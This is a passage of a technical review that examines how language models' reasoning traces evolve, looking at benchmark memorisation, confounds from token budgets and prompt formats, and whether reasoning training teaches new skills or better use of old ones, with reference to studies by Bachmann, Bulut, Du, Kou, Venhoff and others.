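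Bachmann and colleagues report far more guessing on GPQA than on AIME. This was true of Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate of late spikes was 17.6% on GPQA and 6% on AIME 2024, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's rates were nearly the same, at 19% and 20%. Both comparisons are doubtful because the thresholds differed.

### A hard last step or a remembered answer

A late spike can also come from a difficult final calculation. If the calculation has ten operations and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 3% of the time. The potential just before the calculation would then be under 5%, even if all the earlier reasoning was sound. Removing such a trace from pass@k would penalise the model for weak arithmetic rather than for guessing.

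The length of the trace helps to distinguish the two. The last twentieth of a 600-token solution is about 30 tokens, which leaves little room for a long calculation, so a guess is more likely. In a 17,500-token trace, the last twentieth is nearly 900 tokens and could contain substantial work. The failed rollouts would also help. If they apply the right method but make slips, the calculation was the obstacle, whereas unrelated answers suggest the model was guessing.

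The model may also have seen the problem before, since benchmark problems and their solutions are widely available online and some enter the training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the beginning of a problem and checked whether they could supply the rest. Qwen2.5-7B, given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed a MATH-500 question about powers of 2 word for word and then answered it correctly.

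The table shows how often models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

These results are strong evidence that the Qwen models had seen many of the MATH-500 problems and some from AIME 2024. The Qwen2.5 models can't have trained on AIME 2025, which took place after their release. A low score on this test doesn't rule out memorisation, though. Qwen3-8B comes from Qwen3-8B-Base but reproduces far fewer problems, probably because its later training taught it to answer questions instead of completing them.

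A model can know a problem's text without knowing its answer. Given only 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still answered 31% correctly, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 15% correctly, so some of these correct answers may be guesses. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards during reinforcement learning, its MATH-500 score still rose, but it showed no reliable gain on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised.

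Memorisation affects the results above to different degrees. If a model had memorised an answer well, it would produce it in many rollouts, so its potential would not stay below 5%. Memorisation could cause a late spike only if it were weak enough that the answer appeared in just a few attempts out of a hundred, which remains possible on AIME 2024. Memorisation can't explain the inflated pass@k of the Qwen2.5 models on AIME 2025. The transfer results are also more convincing for Qwen3-0.6B on AIME 2025 than for the Qwen2.5 models on AIME 2024, where the start of a solution might have triggered recall of the rest.

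### When the remaining work starts to fit

Budgets can distort comparisons between models. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that several well-known gains from reinforcement learning shrink or vanish when the models are compared with the same sampling budget, prompts and benchmark version. A similar problem can arise within a single trace if every rollout gets the same number of new tokens. A rollout from a late prefix has less reasoning left to do, so it may succeed only because it finishes within the limit.

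In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (September 2026), Yigit Utku Bulut tested how many apparent breakthroughs have this cause. He gave 89 MATH problems to two small models, Google's Gemma-4 E4B and Mistral's Ministral-3 3B, for a total of 178 problem-model pairs. Each model wrote one trace per problem. Bulut cut each trace at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations from each cut, allowing each continuation up to 1,024 more tokens of reasoning and 512 for the answer.

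He then measured two times:

- The *budget-fit time* is the first cut from which at least 75% of the short continuations succeed, provided the next cut also passes. Without a further control, a researcher would call this the breakthrough.
- The *prefix-value time* is the first such cut at which the continuations also beat restarts by at least 50 percentage points, when both have the same total number of tokens.

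To find the second time, Bulut measured how often each model solved each problem from a restart with 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and estimated the values in between. If p(t) is the success rate after a prefix of t tokens and R(C) is the success rate of a restart with C tokens, the prefix's advantage is

advantage = p(t) − R(t + 1,024)

The advantage here is measured against a fresh start with the same budget, not against the previous step.

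Suppose a routine solution takes 2,000 tokens. From a prefix of 512 tokens, the model needs nearly 1,500 more and always reaches its token limit before finishing. From a prefix of 1,024, it needs fewer than 1,000 more and always succeeds. The measured success rate jumps from 0% to 100%, although the reasoning between the two cuts contains no important step. A restart with 2,048 tokens would also succeed every time, so the prefix has no advantage over a restart.

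The table compares this invented problem with two others that show the same jump.

| Invented problem | From the 1,024-token prefix | Restart with 2,048 tokens | Advantage | Restart with 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long but routine | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100% |
| Slow search for a method | 100% | 25% | 75 points | 100% |
| Needs a rare idea | 100% | 25% | 75 points | 25% |

In the second problem, the prefix saves computation, because a restart needs twice as many tokens to do as well. Only the third problem's prefix contains something that a longer restart does not produce. Bulut calls this case *prefix-limited* and classes the first two as *budget-limited*, because a restart with 4,096 tokens solves them at least 75% of the time.

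### One case in 178

Only one of the 178 pairs was prefix-limited. It had a prefix-value time of 896 tokens and an advantage of 75 points.

| Result | Ministral-3 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Short continuations succeed from a prefix of at most 16 tokens | 17 | 26 |
| Budget-limited | 33 | 4 |
| Prefix-limited | 0 | 1 |
| Continuations succeed reliably only from the last cut | 8 | 0 |
| Continuations succeed, but without a large enough advantage | 2 | 3 |
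| Unsolved | 29 | 55 |

The headline figure makes prefix-limited cases look rarer than they are, because it includes 127 pairs that the model either solved almost at once or never solved. These pairs had little or no chance to show a breakthrough mid-trace. Without them, the rate is one in 51. Two more pairs had an advantage of at least 50 points, but Bulut counted them as budget-limited because a restart with 4,096 tokens solved them. They resemble the slow search in the example. Large advantages were still rare.

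The token limit's effect was clearest for Ministral-3. In an early set of problems, it seemed to have breakthroughs mid-trace, but when Bulut raised the limit for continuations to 4,096 tokens, it solved the same problems from a prefix of only 16 tokens. In a later set, he excluded the problems that each model solved almost immediately. Of the rest, Ministral-3 solved none from a restart with 1,024 tokens but 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4 stayed at 10–12% throughout and seemed unable to solve the others at any budget tested.

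Long prefixes were still useful. Bulut examined 13 of Ministral-3's traces in which continuations succeeded reliably from the last cut. For nine of them, he could compare continuing from the prefix with restarting on the same total budget. Continuing did better in all nine, by a median of 31 points. The same comparison for the other four needed restarts with 9,216 tokens, which he had not measured. Compared with restarts with 8,192 tokens, continuing did better in two and tied in two.

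With a larger budget, restarting usually worked as well as continuing from the prefix. In 11 of the 13 cases, the longest restart reached the 75% threshold, and in nine it did at least as well as the prefix. Bulut concludes that accumulated reasoning mostly acts as "compute compression", meaning it reaches the same successes with fewer tokens. But he selected these 13 traces because continuing from a late prefix worked well, which favours the prefix. Some prefixes may also have already contained the answer.

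### Does the budget problem affect the potential?

Bulut's objection does not apply directly to Bachmann and colleagues' curves, because they counted the prefix towards their limit of about 32,000 tokens. The first point on each curve is the potential of the empty prefix, so it gives the success rate of a restart with the same total budget. Subtracting it from any later point gives the advantage of that point's prefix at that budget.

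The token limit could still somewhat affect results for models that write long traces. If many restarts run past 32,000 tokens, a prefix that reaches the middle of a solution quickly will have a higher potential partly because it is more likely to finish in time. That gain comes from tokens the prefix actually saves, not from unequal budgets, but it may not involve an idea. The solutions that Bachmann and colleagues annotated were too short for the limit to matter.

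The two studies seem to differ on how common breakthroughs are, but they used different criteria. On MATH-500, which comes from the same collection as Bulut's problems, Bachmann and colleagues found an insight in 19% to 30% of correct traces, depending on the model. They counted any rise of at least 40 points over one chunk. Bulut's strictest category also required longer restarts to keep failing, so a prefix that meets Bachmann's criterion can easily fail Bulut's.

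Every trace that Bachmann and colleagues counted was a successful attempt from scratch, so the model could already find the answer without help. Suppose the potential starts at 8% and an insight raises it to 50%. On average, the model would need 12.5 attempts from scratch to get one correct answer, but only two continuations from the prefix that includes the insight. The prefix saves a lot of computation, but it does not let the model solve a problem it could never have solved alone.

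This is true of any prefix that a model writes itself, since a restart could in principle produce the same words again. If that happens once in a thousand attempts, four restarts will almost certainly miss it and the answer will look unreachable. A prefix from a stronger model, however, may contain an idea that the weaker model would almost never produce. The transfer experiments are therefore a better test of whether a prefix can extend what a model can solve, provided the weaker model first gets many attempts without the prefix.

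Bulut's results come from one collection of problems and two small models, compressed to 4 bits per weight to run on modest hardware. He had one original trace per pair and only four to eight attempts at each measurement. With four attempts, a prefix with a true success rate of 50% would pass a 75% threshold 31% of the time, so he repeated many of the doubtful measurements. His budgets count only tokens, although continuing from a stored prefix and starting again can require different amounts of computation. Bulut proposes repeating the test on a large model trained by reinforcement learning.

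## Do reasoning-trained models reason differently on mathematics?

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that reasoning-trained models go off on tangents more often than other models, progress less steadily and guess less. On MATH-500, their figures support the claim about tangents. On AIME 2024, though, model families differ more from each other than reasoning-trained models differ from the rest. Studies that compare one model's two modes, or a base model with its trained descendants, provide better evidence. They suggest that reasoning training makes models more reliable and can make them respond more to errors, but that many of the models' visible habits come from the text they learned from.

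### What the curves of six models show

The percentages below are shares of correct traces on AIME 2024, counted with the four rules described earlier.

| Model | Reasoning-trained | Insight | Tangent | Late spike | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
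| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

The same models gave these results on MATH-500:

| Model | Reasoning-trained | Insight | Tangent | Late spike | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 23% | 11% | 1% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 24% | 12% | 1% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 19% | 21% | 1.8% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 22% | 23% | 1.5% | 30% |
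| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 30% | 40% | 1.4% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 28% | 35% | 0.9% | 45% |

Bachmann and colleagues write that only half of the traces are monotone and that reasoning-trained models are more erratic still. No model reached half on either benchmark, and on AIME the two Llama models did about as badly as Qwen3-0.6B. On MATH-500 the steadiest model of all was Qwen3-32B, which is reasoning-trained. (Chance error also lowers these shares, especially for problems that a model solves about half the time.)

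The claim about tangents is better supported, but only on MATH-500, where both Qwen3 models had more tangents than any of the other four. On AIME, the average was 30% for the Qwen3 models and 22% for the others. That 8-point gap is much smaller than the 29-point gap between the Llama and Qwen2.5 models, none of which is reasoning-trained. Comparing only the Llama and Qwen3 models on AIME would suggest that reasoning training reduces tangents.

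Late spikes were common only in the Qwen2.5 models on AIME. The Llama models had fewer of them than Qwen3-0.6B, and on MATH-500 they were below 2% for every model. The paper's other claim about guessing, that larger models do less of it, holds in all three families on AIME.

The task can matter as much as the model. Llama 3.1 8B's monotone share was 15% on AIME, 31% on MATH-500 and 42% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B's shares on the same benchmarks were 42%, 41% and 73%. Bachmann and colleagues give no HumanEval results for reasoning-trained models, so their comparison of these models with others covers only mathematics.

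### Why the six models are hard to compare

None of the six models appears to be a true base model, and no two differ only in reasoning training. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) also makes the common choice to compare reasoning-trained models with instruction-tuned ones, on the grounds that a base model might not follow the question properly, which would make the comparison unfair. But an instruction-tuned model has had training of its own, so the comparison can't show what reasoning training adds to a base model.

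Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 also learned from different data. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented* that Qwen3's developers describe a pretraining stage with a larger share of science, coding, reasoning and synthetic text. The model sizes also differ. The smallest reasoning-trained model has 0.6 billion parameters and the smallest of the others has 1.5 billion, so a difference between them could come from size, data, training or all three.

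Each model's percentages also describe a different set of problems, because they cover only correct traces on problems that the model sometimes failed. A weak model's traces therefore come from the easier problems, while a strong model's traces exclude the problems it found easiest. The tables do not give the number of problems or traces behind each percentage.

Within that set, the problems a model solves most often supply most of the traces. Suppose a model solves ten problems 95% of the time and ten others 5% of the time. With 128 attempts at each, about 95% of its correct traces come from the first ten. Those traces start with a high potential, which leaves little room for an insight and lowers the maximum possible tangent rate. This bias should reduce a strong model's tangent rate, so Qwen3-32B's 35% on MATH-500 is the hardest result to explain away.

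Chunk length affects some rules more than others. Suppose an idea raises the potential steadily from 10% to 50% over 800 tokens. In a trace of 17,500 tokens, the whole rise can fit into one chunk and count as an insight, but in a trace of 4,000 tokens it is spread over four chunks and doesn't count. Longer chunks therefore tend to produce more insights and fewer monotone traces, because both rules compare neighbouring points. This could explain why the Qwen3 models had slightly more insights on MATH-500. It is less likely to explain their tangents, because the tangent rule adds up falls over several chunks.

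However, the token limit could produce tangents in long traces. The prefix counts towards the limit of about 32,000 tokens, so a long stretch without progress leaves less room to finish, and the potential can fall even if the model has made no mistake. This matters most on AIME, where traces are longest.

Finally, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and attempts at the same problem tend to have similar curves. If all attempts at a problem had the same curve, a tangent rate of 40% would have a standard error of about 9 points, more than the 8-point difference in the averages. Some models may also have memorised answers from that year. The higher tangent rate on MATH-500 is probably a real feature of these two Qwen3 models, but the tables cannot establish whether reasoning training caused it.

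### One model with thinking on and off

Du and colleagues avoided most of these differences by running the same Qwen3-1.7B weights with long thinking on and off. They kept both correct and incorrect traces.

They called the potential *high* at a step if the rollouts showed with confidence that it was above 50%, which takes at least 32 successes out of 50. They then sorted every trace into one of six patterns:

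| Pattern | Rule |
|---|---|
| High throughout | The potential is high at every step. |
| Gradual climb | It starts below high and ends high, and no single step supplies half of the climb. |
| Sudden climb | It starts below high and ends high, and one step supplies at least half of the climb. |
| Dip and recover | It starts and ends high but is not high somewhere in between. |
| Reached high but ends low | It is high at some step but not at the end. |
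| Never high | It is not high at any step. |

The climb is the difference between the potential's lowest and highest values in the trace. A climb from 10% to 90% is gradual if the potential rises in four steps of 20 points, and sudden if it goes from 10% to 15%, then to 85% and 90%.

Switching thinking on raised the share of traces that were high throughout from 24% to 61%. Increasing the model's size from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with thinking off, raised it from 25% to 39%. Both increases came almost entirely from traces that would otherwise never have been high, and climbs and recoveries did not become much more common.

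Du and colleagues infer that thinking and scale work by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But a high potential at the first step means only that the model is likely to succeed after the remaining reasoning, and it may not yet be able to state the answer. The result shows that thinking makes success more predictable, but not whether the model needs the thinking to find the answer.

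To save computation, Du and colleagues dropped thinking traces of more than 600 steps and kept the other 81%. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair, because the longest traces probably come from the hardest problems, and without them the thinking traces look more successful. But even if none of the dropped traces were high throughout, the share of all thinking traces that were would still be about 49%, twice the figure without thinking.

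Chance error works in the opposite direction. If a trace's true potential is 75% at every step, an estimate from 50 rollouts falls below the limit about 3% of the time. A trace with 100 such steps would fall below it at least once about 95% of the time by chance. Chance error therefore makes long traces less likely to qualify as high throughout, which makes the increase with thinking more impressive.

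With thinking on, about 0.5% of the steps in AIME 2024 traces were consequential, compared with 1.8% across five benchmarks with thinking off. Much of this difference arises because traces are longer with thinking on. Traces averaged about 1.3 consequential steps with thinking off and 0.8 with it on. For steps that changed the chance of a *correct* answer, the averages were almost identical, at 0.44 and 0.42. These averages cover different benchmarks, since the thinking runs used only GSM8K, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, but they suggest that a longer trace contains about as many consequential steps as a short one.

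The two modes differed more clearly in how they reached wrong answers. For traces that ended in a wrong answer, Du and colleagues tracked the chance of reaching that particular answer.

| How the wrong answer took hold | Thinking off, three model sizes | Thinking on, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Likely from start to finish | 1–3% | 12.4% |
| Gradual climb | 39–46% | 59% |
| Sudden climb | 48–56% | 24% |

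With thinking on, the model was less likely to reach a wrong answer in a single step. A climb counts as "gradual" whether it is a smooth slope or, for example, three separate jumps of similar size. When Du and colleagues looked for extended slopes, they found signs of them in 13% of thinking traces, two to three times the rate in the others. Most of the "gradual" errors are therefore probably a series of wrong steps.

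This is the cleanest available comparison of long and short reasoning, but it can't show the effect of reasoning training because both modes come from the same trained model.

### Loops in a model's internal states

In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training by drawing each trace as a network called a *reasoning graph*. They averaged the model's internal activity over each line of the trace, then sorted all the lines from a benchmark into 200 clusters of similar activity. Each cluster is a node, and an arrow runs from each line's node to the next line's node. Some nodes correspond to recognisable operations, such as addition, multiplication or a line that begins with "Wait".

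They measured three properties of each graph. A *cycle* occurs when the trace leaves a node and later returns to it. The *diameter* is the longest of the shortest routes between any two connected nodes, measured by how different the internal states along the route are. The *small-world index* is high when nodes form tight local groups but short routes still connect distant parts of the network:

S = (C / C_random) / (L / L_random)

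C is the tendency of a node's neighbours to be connected to each other, and L is the average length of the routes. The "random" values are those expected in a random network with the same number of nodes and connections per node.

The main comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-32B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-32B to imitate R1's traces. The table shows the share of graphs with at least one cycle, measured nine tenths of the way through each model's layers.

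| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13% | 61% |
| MATH-500 | 6% | 75% |
| AIME 2024 | 33% | 93% |

The trained model's graphs also had about five cycles each, larger diameters and a small-world index roughly six times as high. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that cycles correspond to "aha moments", in which a model returns to an earlier step and rechecks it, and that larger diameters show wider exploration.

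Trace length alone could produce much of this pattern. If a trace moved among 200 nodes at random, about 17% of ten-line traces would contain a cycle, compared with more than 99% of 50-line traces. Longer traces also have more chances to reach distant nodes, which increases the diameter. The main comparison uses whole traces without adjusting for length, so it can't show whether the models reason differently or just produce more of the same reasoning.

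A cycle does not necessarily involve rechecking either. For example, a model that adds two numbers, multiplies the result and then adds something else returns to the addition node without revising anything. In the 14-billion-parameter model, some cycles came from switching between English and Chinese.

The link with accuracy is weak as well. On AIME, 90% of the graphs from the smallest trained model had a cycle, compared with 93% for the largest, although the largest was far more accurate. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 100%, but with 30 problems, that is only two more than the largest model. The small-world index was only 0.24 for the trained model and 0.04 for the other, and researchers normally call a network small-world only if its index is above 1.

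A training experiment in the same study is more informative. Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on two versions of a set of 1,000 reasoning examples. The model trained on one version scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, against 50.0% for the other, and its graphs had larger diameters. Diameters grew during training with both versions. But the 6.7-point difference is again only two problems, and the higher-scoring version may simply have taught the model to write longer traces.

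### What base models do before reasoning training

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, and reported that self-reflection emerged during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran the base model on 500 MATH questions and found that its answers already contained self-reflection. One answer included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

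To count such behaviour, they searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and separately asked GPT-4o-mini whether each response contained reflection. A response counted only if both methods found reflection. This excluded false matches, such as a solution that used "check again" as an instruction in a search procedure. Nearly all of the base models tested showed some reflection. However, a question counted if any one of its eight responses contained reflection, so the result is better evidence that base models can reflect than of how often they do.

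Reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent and responses much longer. Correct responses grew from about 620 characters in DeepSeek-V3-Base to about 4,970 in R1-Zero, and incorrect ones from about 1,040 to 8,210. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero responses to each question and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. This doesn't show that reflection is useless, because, as with changes of strategy, models may reflect more when an attempt is already going badly.

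Some of the extra length may come from a flaw in the training method. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, averages the training signal over the tokens in each response. A wrong response of 8,000 tokens therefore receives one-eighth the penalty per token of a wrong response of 1,000 tokens, so training favours longer wrong responses over shorter ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this averaging, wrong responses stopped growing steadily longer, and the model reasoned as well as before. A longer trace after reinforcement learning is therefore not in itself a sign of better reasoning.

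The same study shows that a base model's score can depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69% of MATH-500 when given only the question, 51% with Qwen's own prompt format and none with the format used for R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data included questions followed by answers, which would mean the base model was already partly trained to answer questions.

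### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started from a base model that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the trained model still almost never used it. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for example, reached 91% accuracy but wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openings such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not replace it.

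This is strong evidence that a model can improve greatly through reinforcement learning without learning to use words that express doubt. It does not contradict the finding that base models reflect. Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their list of phrases because it produced too many false positives, and in Qwen2.5 models they mostly counted other phrases, such as "double-check". Models can also reconsider a step without using any of these words.

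Models usually pick up the word "wait" from training data. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from a base that lacked the word, 13 began using it. In the Olmo 3 family, "wait" appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main pretraining, then about four times after the developers added thinking traces. Reinforcement learning from that base raised the rate to nearly 13. Someone who saw only this last step could easily conclude that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reconsider, even though the model was already using the word.

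Kou and colleagues also tested whether the function of "wait" had changed, which bears more directly on how a model reasons. They gave the model a series of correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

| Olmo 3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning from the base | 73.7% | 25.4% |

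The trained model used the word more in both cases, but the increase was much larger after a real error. This is among the best evidence that reinforcement learning can change how a model reasons, because the two prefixes differ only in the inserted error. But when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the model's ability to distinguish errors from correct steps changed little.

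Reinforcement learning can also remove the habit of writing "Wait". Kou and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write the word by fine-tuning it on 512 traces, then applied reinforcement learning. After 400 steps, the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens. Accuracy had risen from 41% to 78%, and the average response had shrunk from 2,466 to 767 tokens. The word also disappeared when the token limit was much higher, so shorter answers don't fully explain the change.

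A judge model can get the direction of these changes wrong even when it agrees reasonably well with experts on individual sentences. Human experts found that revisions in Olmo 3 rose from 1.3% to 15.9% of sentences during reinforcement learning. One such judge model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's labels showed a rise like the experts'.

### New skills, or better use of old ones?

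In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to turn a base model into a reasoning model without training it. They sorted the internal activity of a reasoning-trained model into 5 to 15 types of reasoning behaviour. For each type, they found a *steering vector*, a change to the base model's internal activity that pushes the model towards that behaviour.

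The base model then wrote the solution, with help from the reasoning-trained model. Whenever the two would have chosen different next tokens, the reasoning-trained model's activity determined which behaviour was due, and the matching vector steered the base model towards it. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning-trained − base)

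Three of the nine pairs had the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, and so give the clearest comparison. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Reasoning-trained model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning-trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61% | 82% | 96% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of R1 | 61% | 66% | 98% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 61% | 66% | 98% | 14% |

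Across all benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained only by reinforcement learning. The paper gives 11% for models trained by imitation, but that figure seems to include QwQ-32B, and the four imitation-trained pairs alone average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones.

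The positive half of this conclusion is well supported. Steering affected only 5–12% of the tokens, and random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. But the hybrid uses the reasoning-trained model throughout, so the base model is not working alone. On the two sets of competition problems, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter hybrids recovered only about 50–60% of the gap, so there may be something that steering did not capture.

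A low recovery is harder to interpret because the method may have failed to find the right vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. Token limits may also have lowered recovery. Their paper reports a limit of 2,048 tokens for every model and a score of 93% on MATH-500 for R1-Distill-1.5B, but Liu and colleagues measured only 52% for that model with 3,000 tokens and 77% with 8,000. If the imitation-trained models actually had a higher limit than the hybrids, the hybrids had little chance of matching their long traces.

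The choice of prompt also changes the size of the gap. Qwen2.5-32B scored 61% on MATH-500 when Venhoff and colleagues tested it, but 11% when Kou and colleagues used the prompt format of its reasoning-trained descendant. The apparent gain from the same training is 35 points in the first case and 81 in the second. Some of this gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format rather than learning to reason.

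*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a steering vector taken from a base model's activations reliably caused backtracking in the reasoning-trained version, but not in the base model itself. The base model already represented something related to backtracking, which fits the idea that training puts existing representations to new use. But the result also suggests that steering a base model is not always enough to produce the behaviour.

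### Why the strongest models are missing

Nobody has published curves of this kind for the strongest models of 2026. When a company shows only summaries of a model's reasoning, researchers have no trace to resample. The curves also take a lot of compute. Bachmann and colleagues note that reasoning models regularly write 128,000 tokens on hard mathematics problems. One curve for such a trace, with 20 points and 128 rollouts at each, would take about 160 million tokens.

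The usual benchmarks have also become too easy, so most of the curves would be flat. Du and colleagues therefore recommend problems at the edge of a model's abilities, which for the best models means problems harder than AIME's. Results from small models on AIME may not carry over to large models on research problems, because the large models could fail for different reasons.

Even for open models, it is becoming hard to find a suitable base model for comparison. Kou and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 96% on MATH-500, but Alibaba had released no base version of it. All four Qwen3.5 base models they tested already wrote "wait" about once or twice per 1,000 tokens. Recent base models may have been trained on so many reasoning traces that much of the change researchers want to measure has already happened before reasoning training begins.

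### An experiment that could settle the question

A better comparison would use models with the same pretraining. Qwen2.5-32B is a good candidate because it has an instruction-tuned version as well as the three reasoning-trained descendants in the table above. Olmo 3 would be a useful second family because its developers released checkpoints from pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning. Comparing them could show at which stage the curves change.

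The problems should be new, so that no model has memorised them, and should cover a wide range of difficulty. Each model would first attempt every problem many times from scratch. The experimenter would use half of these attempts to choose problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, and the other half to estimate its starting potential on them. Using the same attempts for both would favour problems on which the model had been lucky or unlucky.

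Matching the models by starting potential gives the stronger ones harder problems. A separate comparison should therefore use only the problems that fall within the range for every model, even if there are few. Each model should have a prompt format that suits it, and all should have the same total token limit. The curves should include wrong traces, and the traces should be cut both at equal fractions of their length and at equal numbers of tokens.

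The most important addition would be to have each model continue the others' traces as well as its own. Suppose Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's chance of success jumps from 20% to 70% at some point in one of its traces. If the base model's chance jumps at the same point when it continues that trace, the text contains something both models can use. If only the reasoning-trained model's chance jumps, the models differ in what they can do with the text.

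| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The curves match once starting potential and length are equal | Reasoning training mainly makes models more reliable and their traces longer |
| The curves differ, whichever model continues the traces | The models write different kinds of trace |
| The curves differ mainly according to which model continues the traces | The models differ in how well they use what is already written |

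The compute required would be high but manageable. With 400 traces per model, 20 cuts per trace and 128 rollouts per cut, a model that writes 10,000 tokens per trace would need about 5 billion tokens of rollouts. Continuing traces from the other models would multiply this total several times.

The experiment would also need more than one training run for each method. The Olmo 3 developers' reinforcement learning made "wait" about 1.6 times as common after 400 steps, while the recipe used by Kou and colleagues made it slightly rarer, starting from the same base model. With only one model for each method, an experimenter could easily mistake the effect of one recipe for the effect of reasoning training in general.
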